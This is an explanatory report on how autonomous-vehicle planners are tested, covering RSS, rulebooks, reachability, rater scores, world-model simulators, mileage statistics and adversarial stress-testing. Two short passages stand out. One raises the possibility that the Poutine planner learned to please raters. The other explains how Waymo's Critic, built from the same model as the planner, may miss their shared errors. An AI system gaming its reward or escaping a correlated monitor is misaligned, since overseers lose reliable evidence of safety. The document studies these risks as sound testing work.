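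When the distance falls to the minimum, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which here means braking at b or harder. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules from which the absence of collisions can be proved mathematically. A tester can check the rule from the positions and speeds alone, without knowing why the planner chose its path or whether a human would have chosen it. For example, when the Tartu policy gave way on the main road, it would have passed as long as it kept its distances.

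However, *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the theorem's proof requires other road users to meet constraints too. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, for instance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) divides the responsibility between them, so the distance is sufficient only if both brake. A drunk driver who does not brake can still hit a car that has followed every rule. Under RSS, that car is not to blame, which helps a court assign liability but does not protect the passengers.

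The distance is also very sensitive to the chosen parameters. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap in the example drops from 43.2 to 23.9 metres. The lower value of b allows for wet roads and worn tyres, but leaves a gap that other drivers will cut into. Proponents can reply that the parameters are at least public, so a regulator can argue about b directly, whereas the same trade-off inside a neural network is hidden.

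### When a car has to break a rule

A policy can keep the distances RSS requires and still drive badly. The Tartu policy's detour around a red light through the oncoming lane violates no RSS distance if nothing is coming. A tester also needs traffic rules precise enough for a computer to check, and a way to decide when the car may break them.

Temporal logic provides the precise form. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "at every moment" and F for "at some later moment". A rule about a solid centre line could be

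G( over_line → (person_in_lane ∧ oncoming_lane_clear) ) and G( over_line → F₍₀,₅₎ in_lane ).

The first part allows the car to be over the line only while there is a person in its lane and the oncoming lane is clear. The second requires it to return within five seconds. The exact wording matters, as it did for the penalty that the Tartu policy circumvented.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, gives each rule a margin as well as a pass or fail result. If the car must always stay at least a metre from pedestrians, the margin is the smallest distance during the manoeuvre minus one metre. A path that comes within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian has a margin of −0.2 metres, and one that comes within 3 metres has a margin of 2 metres. Testers can use the margin to rank thousands of manoeuvres and look first at those that only just passed.

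A formula like the one for the solid line handles an exception only if its writer anticipated it, and a writer who planned for a child may not have thought of a fallen tree. A rulebook, a set of rules ranked by priority, handles exceptions more generally. Each path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule. To compare two paths, the computer finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and chooses the path that breaks that rule less.

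Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can either brake in its lane or cross a solid line into an empty oncoming lane.

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a person | Hits the child at 5 m/s | 0 |
| Do not hit a vehicle | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on your side of a solid line | 0 | 0.8 m over |
| Brake and steer gently | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Crossing the line is better because it does better on the top rule, so the rulebook needs no exception for children. The same order covers the fallen tree if the rulebook ranks avoiding objects above not crossing lines. A manoeuvre can also be approved this way even if no human has ever made it.

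A strict order can endanger people in other vehicles, though. If a van were in the oncoming lane, the rulebook would still choose to cross the line, because no collision with a vehicle, however violent, can outweigh even a slight collision with a person. Designers can fix this by replacing the top two rules with a single one that measures total expected injury, but then they need a model of injury and have to decide how to weigh a passenger against a pedestrian. They can also leave two rules unranked, but then the rulebook sometimes has no answer.

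### Keeping a way out

Rules describe what other road users ought to do. Reachability analysis starts from what they are physically able to do. If another car is at position x₀ with speed v, can brake at up to B and can accelerate at up to a, then after t seconds it must be somewhere between

x₀ + vt − ½Bt² and x₀ + vt + ½at²,

as long as it has not yet stopped. With B = 8 and a = 3 m/s², the interval is 5.5 metres long after one second and 49.5 metres after three, plus the length of the car. A similar calculation gives the sideways range. Together they make up the car's reachable set, the ground it could occupy at time t.

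The planner's path passes if it always leaves a collision-free way out. Before the car commits to the next stretch of its path, the computer looks for a fallback manoeuvre that starts at the end of that stretch and brings the car to a safe stop. If E(t) is the ground the car would cover during the fallback and Oᵢ(t) is the reachable set of road user i, the requirement is that

E(t) and Oᵢ(t) do not overlap, for every i and every t until the car has stopped.

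If the search succeeds, the car drives the next stretch and the computer repeats the check. If it fails, the car carries out the fallback from the previous check, which is still available. A car that starts with a fallback therefore always has one, provided that the reachable sets are correct. The RSS following distance applies the same idea to a simple case, where the only other road user is a car ahead that can brake at no more than B.

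This criterion suits unusual manoeuvres best, because it doesn't refer to human habits or require predicting anyone's intentions. But the reachable sets grow with the square of time. A car that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could be 9 metres to either side after three seconds, which is two and a half lanes. In dense traffic the sets soon cover the whole road, so a car can meet the criterion only by never setting off. This is the middle-lane problem from the original RSS paper.

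Engineers therefore limit which movements a reachability check allows for. They may assume that other drivers stay in their lanes and do not reverse. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the check drops that assumption for them and expands the set of positions they could reach. The predictions in Schumann and colleagues' driver model change in a similar way when an oncoming car leaves its lane. This adjustment comes late when someone breaks a rule suddenly. A reachability check also has no set for a pedestrian it has not been told about, so a careful version assumes there is one at the edge of every hidden area and slows the car accordingly.

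### Human graders and trained critics

Some qualities of driving are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a swerve was an overreaction, so Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings in *WOD-E2E*. They selected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each from Waymo's recordings, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, including a flock of birds on the road and a falling scooter. For each validation and test segment, raters chose three paths to grade from a range generated by a trained model. Each path started with 10 points and lost two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more if several problems coincided. At least one path in each scene had to score at least 6, the threshold for a safe and feasible path.

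To grade a new planner automatically, the researchers compare its path with the three rated ones. If a rated path has score s, the planner receives

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where m is its distance from the rated path divided by a tolerance. At 11 m/s and above, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The larger of the two ratios counts as m. The computer takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

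Among 19 planners, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between the score and closeness to the recorded drive, so the score measures something other than imitation. But it drops steeply away from the rated paths. Even next to a path with a perfect 10, a planner that exceeds the tolerance by 40% at both times gets the minimum score of 4. In one scene, a planner that turned right where every rated path turned left also got 4. An excellent escape that no rater had selected would get 4 too, even though the raters could have recognised it as good if they had seen it.

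Planners may also learn to please the raters. Poutine, which was trained with this score as its reward, achieved 7.99, the highest of the six planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. It may drive better, or it may have learned what raters like, and we can't tell which from the score.

Human raters can't watch millions of miles a week, so Waymo trained a network it calls the Critic to look for undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. The Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law and braking comfort, so engineers can focus on the most complex cases. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each task. If that model has learned to classify a coned-off lane as open, the driving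 software may enter the lane and the Critic may not flag the error.

The danger depends on how often the two fail together:

P(bad and missed) = P(bad) × P(missed | bad).

Suppose the planner makes a bad choice once in 10,000 manoeuvres. If the Critic misses 5% of bad choices, one in 200,000 manoeuvres is bad and goes unnoticed. If a flaw shared by the planner and the Critic causes most of the bad choices, and the Critic misses 60% of them, about one in 17,000 manoeuvres is bad and goes unnoticed. A test on ordinary driving errors would measure the 5% miss rate but wouldn't reveal the 60% rate.

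The Critic need not repeat the planner's mistakes, even though they share an origin. It works on recordings, so it can see what happened next, and the large version that trains it does not have to run in a car. A recording can show that a prediction about a cyclist was wrong, but it can't reveal a wrong belief about an empty closed lane, because nothing happens there afterward. Waymo also checks the planner's paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and uses complaints from riders and residents to find problems. Outsiders such as the Austin school district are valuable because they don't share the network's training. Developers can estimate the 60% figure by giving the Critic recordings of known mistakes, particularly those the planner still makes, and by having people review a random sample of drives that the Critic approved.

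### One swerve, several verdicts

Suppose a driverless car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a freeway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A toolbox one metre wide falls from a truck and comes to rest in the middle of the lane, 60 metres ahead. Another car is alongside on the left, and a third is 25 metres behind. The paved shoulder on the right is empty and three metres wide. The planner reacts in 0.3 seconds. If the car braked as hard as NIEON would, without steering, it would hit the toolbox at about 40 km/h. Instead it holds its speed, moves two metres to the right, passes the toolbox with half a metre to spare and returns to its lane. This manoeuvre is just within NIEON's steering limits.

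| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 model drivers | None | They cover cut-ins, cut-outs and braking by the car ahead |
| NIEON | Pass, if the test covers debris | The model driver crashes |
| RSS following distance | Fail | The car did not brake |
| Rulebook | Pass | Hitting an object ranks above leaving the lane |
| Reachability | Depends | The driver behind might use the shoulder too |
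| Rater score | 4, or up to 10 | It depends on whether raters chose a path along the shoulder |

Passing the NIEON test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Scanlon and colleagues exclude swerves that leave the roadway, and American traffic codes usually define the roadway as excluding the shoulder. A swerve to the left would hit the neighbouring car, so NIEON can only brake. With a one-second response it hits the toolbox at about 78 km/h, and almost anything the planner does is better. Kusano and colleagues also define a collision as contact with another road user, so a test with a toolbox may not count at all. ReD has a preference against leaving the road but can do so. The model it is based on steered towards the shoulder to avoid an oncoming car that only partly entered its lane, so ReD might well make the same swerve here.

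Under RSS, the minimum distance from a stationary object at this speed is 139 metres, so the car is in danger from the moment the toolbox lands, and the proper response is to brake. RSS, which Mobileye developed, also includes a duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another, and that would allow the swerve. The two rules conflict here, and a tester would need a rulebook that ranks them.

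The rater score is the most erratic. Xu and colleagues argue that a car may reasonably go partly off the road in an emergency, and they criticise other measures for penalising this. But if their raters had chosen three paths that brake in the lane, the swerving car would be about 80 metres ahead of those paths after five seconds, when the tolerance is 7.2 metres. It would score 4, below the raters' threshold for safe driving.

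The most serious objection comes from reachability. The swerve passes if the calculation assumes that the driver behind will stay in the lane and leave the shoulder free, but that driver also has a toolbox ahead and may swerve onto the shoulder too. If the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s² on the shoulder while the car behind accelerates at 3 m/s², the 25-metre gap closes in 2.7 seconds. If the driverless car holds its speed instead, the gap lasts 4.1 seconds, about long enough to pass the toolbox and return to the lane. Holding speed therefore makes the swerve safer for the driver behind, even though it fails the RSS rule.

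This objection deserves more weight than the fail under RSS or the 4 from the raters, because it identifies somebody who could get hurt. The other two low marks come from a rule that covers only braking and a formula limited to three paths. A tester could settle the matter by finding out what drivers do when the car in front suddenly swerves onto the shoulder and reveals a toolbox. Few people have been in that position, so the tester would have to stage it.

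## How are situations nobody has driven created for testing, and can the results be trusted?

Staging the toolbox swerve would require a closed road, several cars and drivers who don't know what is coming, and it would test only one version of the event. A simulator can run thousands of versions without endangering anyone, but it has to generate everything the planner would sense and everything other people would do. The less a scene resembles any recorded drive, the more of this a designer or a trained model has to invent.

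### From altered recordings to rebuilt streets

The smallest change to a recorded drive is to send the car along a different path. nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, lets a planner do this in a logged scene and checks whether the car hits anything. It represents road users only as boxes on a map, so it cannot test a planner that needs camera images.

The CARLA simulator generates images. Artists and engineers have to build its roads and vehicles by hand, and the result looks like a video game, but the tester controls everything. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unusual CARLA scene with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in the result comes from the unusual feature. The researchers do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

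A third method rebuilds a real street from a recorded drive. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, use 3D Gaussian splatting, which fills a virtual space with soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each has a position, size, orientation and opacity. The colour C of a pixel comes from all the ellipsoids along its line of sight, nearest first:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the nearer ellipsoids. Training adjusts the ellipsoids until the pictures match the recorded photographs, and the program can then draw the street from positions where no camera has been.

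Ellipsoids at the wrong depth can match every photograph and still bend the lane markings when the car moves sideways, so HUGSIM forces the road surface to be locally flat. The recording also shows most cars from one side only, so Zhou and colleagues insert cars photographed from all sides. Some of these follow ordinary driving rules, and others steer at the tested car. NeuroNCAP, a similar simulator, renders its images with a neural network. According to Zhou and colleagues, it runs slower than real time, produces poorer images away from the recorded path, and needs people to script the other cars.

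Generative world models can create scenes that differ the most from recorded drives. They learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, then generate new sensor data frame by frame. Waymo built its February 2026 World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and has used it to simulate a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

### One cycle of a generated drive

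NVIDIA has published a more detailed account of its own world model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). A test runs as follows:

1. A developer supplies a first camera image, a text prompt that sets the weather and light, and a map with lane lines, signals and a box for each road user.
2. The planner sends its trajectory to a simulation program, which moves the car along it and redraws the map as the car's cameras would see it.
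3. OmniDreams starts from random noise and removes it in two passes, guided by the redrawn map, the prompt and its memory of earlier frames. With four cameras, this produces 16 new frames for each.
4. The planner receives the frames and chooses its next trajectory, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

At 30 frames a second, 16 frames last 0.53 seconds. The paths of the car and the other road users cannot change during that time, so NVIDIA's engineers let the planners replan only once every 0.53 seconds in this test. Under its usual protocol, Alpamayo 1.5 replans ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in 0.53 seconds, and a planner that would have reacted sooner on a real road cannot do so in this test.

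OmniDreams generates only camera images, while Waymo's model also generates lidar data. Lidar was harder to learn because Waymo's model is built on Genie 3, which learned from ordinary video. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to turn what it had learned from video into the output of Waymo's own sensors. Engineers can change the scene with a prompt, move the other road users, or give the car a different route. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

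To test a planner on an object that nobody has recorded, NVIDIA's developers edit the object into the first image. OmniDreams, the world model, initially handled such images poorly because the map had no box for the added animal. The developers then trained a version with some boxes randomly removed, and it learned to continue an object's motion without one. The world model therefore determines how the animal moves in the planner's test, and a real animal might move differently.

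Image quality also declines during a run. NVIDIA measured this with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video, with lower values meaning they are more alike. The distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

### How scores fall away from the recorded path

Generating images at every step is slow. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2, which prepares the images in advance and tests a planner in two stages. In the first, the planner sees a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. In the second, it sees images that a Gaussian-splatting program has drawn from various positions around the place where the human driver was four seconds later. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and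 five metres apart lengthwise. The planner makes a new plan from each. The final score is

s = s₁ · (Σ wᵢ s₂ᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where s₁ is the score of the first plan, s₂ᵢ the score of the plan from position i, and dᵢ the distance from that position to the end of the first plan. The constant σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, so the positions nearest to where the planner was heading count most.

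Each plan gets a score for progress and comfort, and the score is reduced or set to zero if the car collides, leaves the road, drives against traffic or runs a red light. NAVSIM v2 does not penalise a violation if the human driver in the recording also committed it, for example by briefly using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. A planner still loses points for a justified violation that the human driver did not commit.

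The navhard test set contains 450 real scenes with difficult traffic, such as turns across oncoming cars, and 5,462 scenes rendered from new positions. Drive-JEPA, the planner that Jain and colleagues tested, scored 87.9 on navtest, a set of 12,146 ordinary scenes, and 41.2 on navhard. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because navtest has one stage and navhard multiplies the scores of two. Drive-JEPA scored 78.4 in the first stage of navhard and 52.8 in the second. If it had scored 78.4 in both, its total would have been about 61, so most of the remaining 20-point drop comes from the situations its own plans would lead to. The share of plans with a collision or another serious failure rose from 8.7% in the first stage to 28.6% in the second.

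Poor images could also lower the scores. Cao and colleagues checked this with LTF, a planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, and 44.2 on artificial images from new positions. Switching to artificial images therefore lowered the score by 1.3 points, and changing position lowered it by another 16.8. Artificial images are usually worse away from the recorded path, and there are no photographs from the new positions to compare them with. But LTF mapped its surroundings almost as accurately from the new positions (36.9) as from the old ones (37.6). The new positions are also harder to drive from regardless of image quality. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives exact positions instead of images, stayed on the road in 98.8% of cases in the first stage and 90.6% in the second.

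NAVSIM v2 scores predict closed-loop results in nuPlan fairly well. Across 83 planners, the scores accounted for 80% of the variation in those results, compared with 70% for scores from a one-stage test. However, nuPlan is also a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

### Textbook planners on a learned model's perception

A planner that crashes in a simulated scene may have chosen badly or received bad information from perception. To separate the two causes, Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced only the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023. UniAD detects road users, forecasts their motion and marks the drivable road before its learned planner chooses a path. Look substituted sixteen hand-written planners, each combining one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways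 to drive along it.

The best of the sixteen planners first searches for a path around stationary obstacles, using only arcs a car can steer. It then optimises steering and speed over three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with the forecast positions of other road users. Look tested the planners in HUGSIM's 436 scenarios, which give a score from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Nine of the sixteen scored above UniAD's planner, although Look had not tuned any of them for HUGSIM.

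| What the inserted car does | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Comes towards the tested car | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses its path | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several cars of different types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No inserted car | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
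| Steers at the tested car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be either perception or planning. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered at it, because it checked its plan against UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the turn.

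The result doesn't show that hand-written planners are better in general. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also has no penalty for using the oncoming lane, which may favour planners that swing wide round obstacles. UniAD's planner uses the network's internal features, whereas the textbook planners use only its outputs, such as detected objects. A flaw in the artificial images could disturb those features without changing which objects are detected, so some of the 31 crashes might not have happened with real images.

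Look's test on real images compared the plans with recorded traffic to measure how often they would have caused a collision. The best HUGSIM planner's plans would have caused collisions less often than UniAD's by one measure (0.24% against 0.53%), but more often by a coarser one (0.79% against 0.28%).

### World models that expect a safe ending

Recorded drives nearly always end safely, even when they include a dangerous moment. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of two world models, Vista and GEM, that had learned from such recordings. For each of 100 dashcam videos of real crashes, the researchers gave both models the image from half a second before impact and the car's recorded path, and had them generate what came next. Vista produced a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In the other cases, most often the car left the path it was supposed to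 follow or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

The researchers then trained a model on videos of both accidents and ordinary driving, and it produced the collision in 86 cases. It produced a false collision in 8% of 50 safe clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. Its training videos came from the same collection as the test videos, so it may do worse on other footage.

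They also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path. At each of 30 moments after the dummy started to cross, each model generated one future in which the van braked and one in which it kept going, and a formula scored both to select the better one. Braking always scored higher in the new model's futures but did so only 30% of the time in Vista's, because the gap to the dummy often failed to close in Vista's generated video.

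OmniDreams is less exposed to this error because its map sets where other road users go. But an animal edited into the first image has no box on the map, so the model has to predict the animal's movement from patterns learned in training. Unusual actions by the tested car can cause similar errors. *ReSim* (2025) reports that world models trained only on expert driving hallucinate when the car does something no expert would do. These models are therefore least reliable for a learned planner's odd manoeuvres, which testers most need to examine. To correct this, the researchers added dangerous driving from a simulator to the training data.

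### Simulated people, images and tyres

Simulated road users may also behave unlike people. In NAVSIM v2, the other cars adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead and follow the centre of their lane, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. If a tester simulated the toolbox swerve with such traffic, the driver behind would never use the shoulder, so the swerve would pass without testing the most important question, which is whether a real driver would. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) warns that unrealistic reactions can also teach bad driving, for example by giving a collision-avoiding policy a reason not to stop at intersections.

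Some studies compare a simulator with the real world. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system three times each on a real road, in a conventional simulator and in a simulator with more realistic images made by Gaussian splatting. The system never finished the route in the conventional simulator and always finished it with the Gaussian-splatting images. An engineer who used only the conventional simulator would have looked for a fault in the driving system.

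*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a closer match for a world model. The researchers passed real camera images through the simulation and compared the resulting plans with those from the originals. The ends of the four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This shows that the simulation's processing does little harm to images that have a real original. The comparison doesn't test images from places the car never went, and the other road users in these simulations only repeat their recorded paths.

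The simulator's physics can be wrong too, especially in violent manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a stunt turn from reverse in simulation and in a real car at about 6 m/s. Both cars rotated in the same way, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real peak body roll. A tester who checked only the car's path would have missed these errors, and relying on the simulated roll could hide a risk of tipping over.

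Few studies compare safety outcomes in simulated and real tests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between the two kinds of test. Of these, 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate. Realistic images are useful evidence, but they do not establish that a planner that crashes in the simulator would crash on the road, or that one that passes would be safe.

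There is some evidence that simulators can rank planners correctly. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a measure of planning error weighted by uncertainty best predicted driving performance in simulation, and was also first or second among the measures on real roads. NVIDIA compared four planners in OmniDreams and in NuRec, its simulator based on reconstructed drives, and found the same order in both. The orders would match by chance only once in 24 times, but this one was easy to guess because three of the planners were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. NVIDIA also treats NuRec as a stand-in for reality, and it counted incidents only within four metres of the recorded path, where a reconstruction is most reliable and a generative model is least needed.

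### When no real counterpart exists

How much a passed test is worth depends on how often the simulator reproduces real crashes. Let q be the share of scenes of some kind in which the planner would really crash, r the share of those crashes that the simulator reproduces, and f the share of safe scenes in which it produces a false crash. If the planner passes, the chance that it would still crash on the road is

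q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

Suppose q is 10%. With Vista's results from half a second before impact (r = 0.09 and f = 0.02), a pass lowers the chance of a crash only to 9.4%. With the results of the model trained on accidents (r = 0.86 and f = 0.08), a pass lowers the chance to 1.7%.

Nobody can measure r for a kind of scene that has never occurred. Guan and colleagues list validating world models among the field's open problems. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its model. Waymo wrote in its account of its safety methods that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they are in full control.

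Engineers can validate parts of an invented scene separately. They can compare a simulated toolbox with photographs and lidar scans of a real one, and compare the simulated car's braking and swerving with measurements from a test track. They can also put people in a driving simulator and record what they do when a car ahead moves onto the shoulder. Each comparison supports one part of the simulation, but engineers still have to assume that the parts work together correctly. A crash in simulation is often easier to check than a pass, because engineers can trace it to a cause, such as a planner that ignores cyclists, and look for the same fault in the real software.

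A tester can also vary whatever remains uncertain, such as the shoulder's grip and the following driver's reaction in the toolbox scene. If the swerve is safe for every plausible combination, the exact values matter less. If it is safe only when the driver behind stays in the lane, the tester knows to find out whether real drivers would do so.

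## How are rare failures found, and how is their risk estimated?

Serious failures are rare, so testers need a great many trials to see enough of them. This is true of road tests and would be true even in a perfect simulator.

### What a clean record can show

Let λ be the probability that a car kills someone in a given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn). After n clean miles, a tester can reject with 95% confidence any λ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives is

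λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 272 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 431 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required distance without a death to 303 million miles.

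In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about 16 months. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take far more miles. If its true death rate is 20% below the human one, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 11 billion miles, or 54 years at Waymo's present pace. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show that a car matches the human rate.

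A single rare situation can be as hard to assess as the death rate. To show that a car fails in fewer than 1% of its encounters with a situation, a tester needs about 300 encounters without a failure. If the situation occurs once in 10 million miles, the test requires 3 billion miles, which would take Waymo 14 years to drive. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, and the school-bus recall showed how much one software release can change.

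In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who has reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem proposes asking how much driving without a death adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose they are 90% sure that the death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and allow a 10% chance that it is 2. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the rate is 2 falls to 2.4%. If they had started by considering the two rates equally likely, it would still be 18%. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which must come from other kinds of evidence.

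### The price of random simulation

Simulation is the obvious other source. The simplest method draws situations at random from a model of ordinary traffic and counts the crashes. If p is the probability of a crash in one run, the relative error after n runs is

√((1 − p) / np) ≈ 1 / √(np).

A relative error of 10% therefore requires np = 100, or about 100 crashes. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. Crashes accumulate slowly even at much higher rates. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a planner that generates 200 possible developments at each step and plans against the worst 40. It failed 11 times in 130,000 simulations, a rate of 0.846 in 10,000 with a relative error of 30%.

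Those simulations did not need camera images. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to render 5.4 seconds of realistic video for six cameras. At that speed, 100 million such clips would take one GPU 16,000 years.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing replaces random draws with a search. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents it as a way to find the most probable path to a failure, and demonstrates it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk:

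1. The simulator puts the car and a pedestrian at their starting points.
2. A search program chooses a disturbance for the next instant, which sets how the pedestrian accelerates and how far the car's sensors misjudge the pedestrian's position and speed.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the driving software responds, and the search program receives the disturbance's probability and a signal if the car has crashed.
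4. When the run ends, the program adds up its reward, adjusts its choices by reinforcement learning and starts again.

The reward makes the program look for likely crashes as well as for crashes. In simplified form, from Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, it is

- 0 on reaching a crash,
- −α − βd if time runs out first, where α is a large penalty and d is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and
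- log P(a) at every other step, where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance a.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to a crash gets the highest total. Three disturbances with a probability of 10% each give a total of −6.9. Two with a probability of 90% each and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 give −9.4. The program therefore favors the first path, which is about 12 times as likely.

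The car in the crosswalk study ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search exploited this. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose a simple driving model that they knew was unsafe, so the study shows that the search works but provides no evidence about modern planners. Which crash counts as most probable also depends on their model of pedestrians, who on average keep walking at the same velocity whether or not a car is coming. The search can also settle on a crash that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

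The total risk of a crash can be far higher than the probability of the most likely path to one. If that path has a probability of one in a billion and a million other paths to a crash are each half as likely, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 2,000.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues found that the method tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same kind. In one, the car slowed and the pedestrian walked into its side. The researchers changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had first broken the RSS rules, and the search then found a crash in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. A second change rewarded crashes unlike those already found. The first change has the same faults as RSS, which would also have classed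 the swerve around the toolbox as a violation.

Lee also describes a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where only one fails. Engineers could use it to compare old and new software before an update, but it could have caught the school-bus fault only if the simulator contained school buses.

### Attacks aimed at one planner

Rendering video takes too much computation for such a search to be practical with an end-to-end model. Seyam and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, published a way around this problem in October 2026.

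The researchers first examined how two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crash in the NeuroNCAP simulator. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner's perception had detected the other car. This used a lenient threshold, which required detecting the car at least half the time, but at a 70% threshold the shares were still 93% for SparseDrive and 89% for DiffusionDrive. The researchers call these collisions planning failures, but some may be forecasting failures, because a planner can detect a car and still misjudge where it is going.

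Since perception mostly worked, they could search without images:

1. They copied the planner's last stage, which turns internal features into a path, and froze it. They then trained a small adapter to produce those features from exact positions and map lanes. Together these form a surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the planner.
2. They took a recorded scene and adjusted one car's steering and acceleration so that it would meet the tested car on the path that the surrogate predicted. Because the surrogate is differentiable, a computer can calculate which small change to the attacker brings the two closer. Penalties kept the attacker on the road and its movements realistic.
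3. They sorted the attacks into 25 cells by timing and angle of approach, so that the search had to explore different kinds of crash.
4. They held the attacker's path fixed and looked for an escape that stayed at least 4 metres clear of it after a one-second reaction time. They discarded the 15% of attacks that had none.
5. They rendered 50 surviving scenes per planner as video and trained the real planner's last stage on them, with the escape as the correct answer.

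The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and the researchers estimate that a search with the real planner would have taken 4,300. Before the extra training, SparseDrive crashed into the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26.

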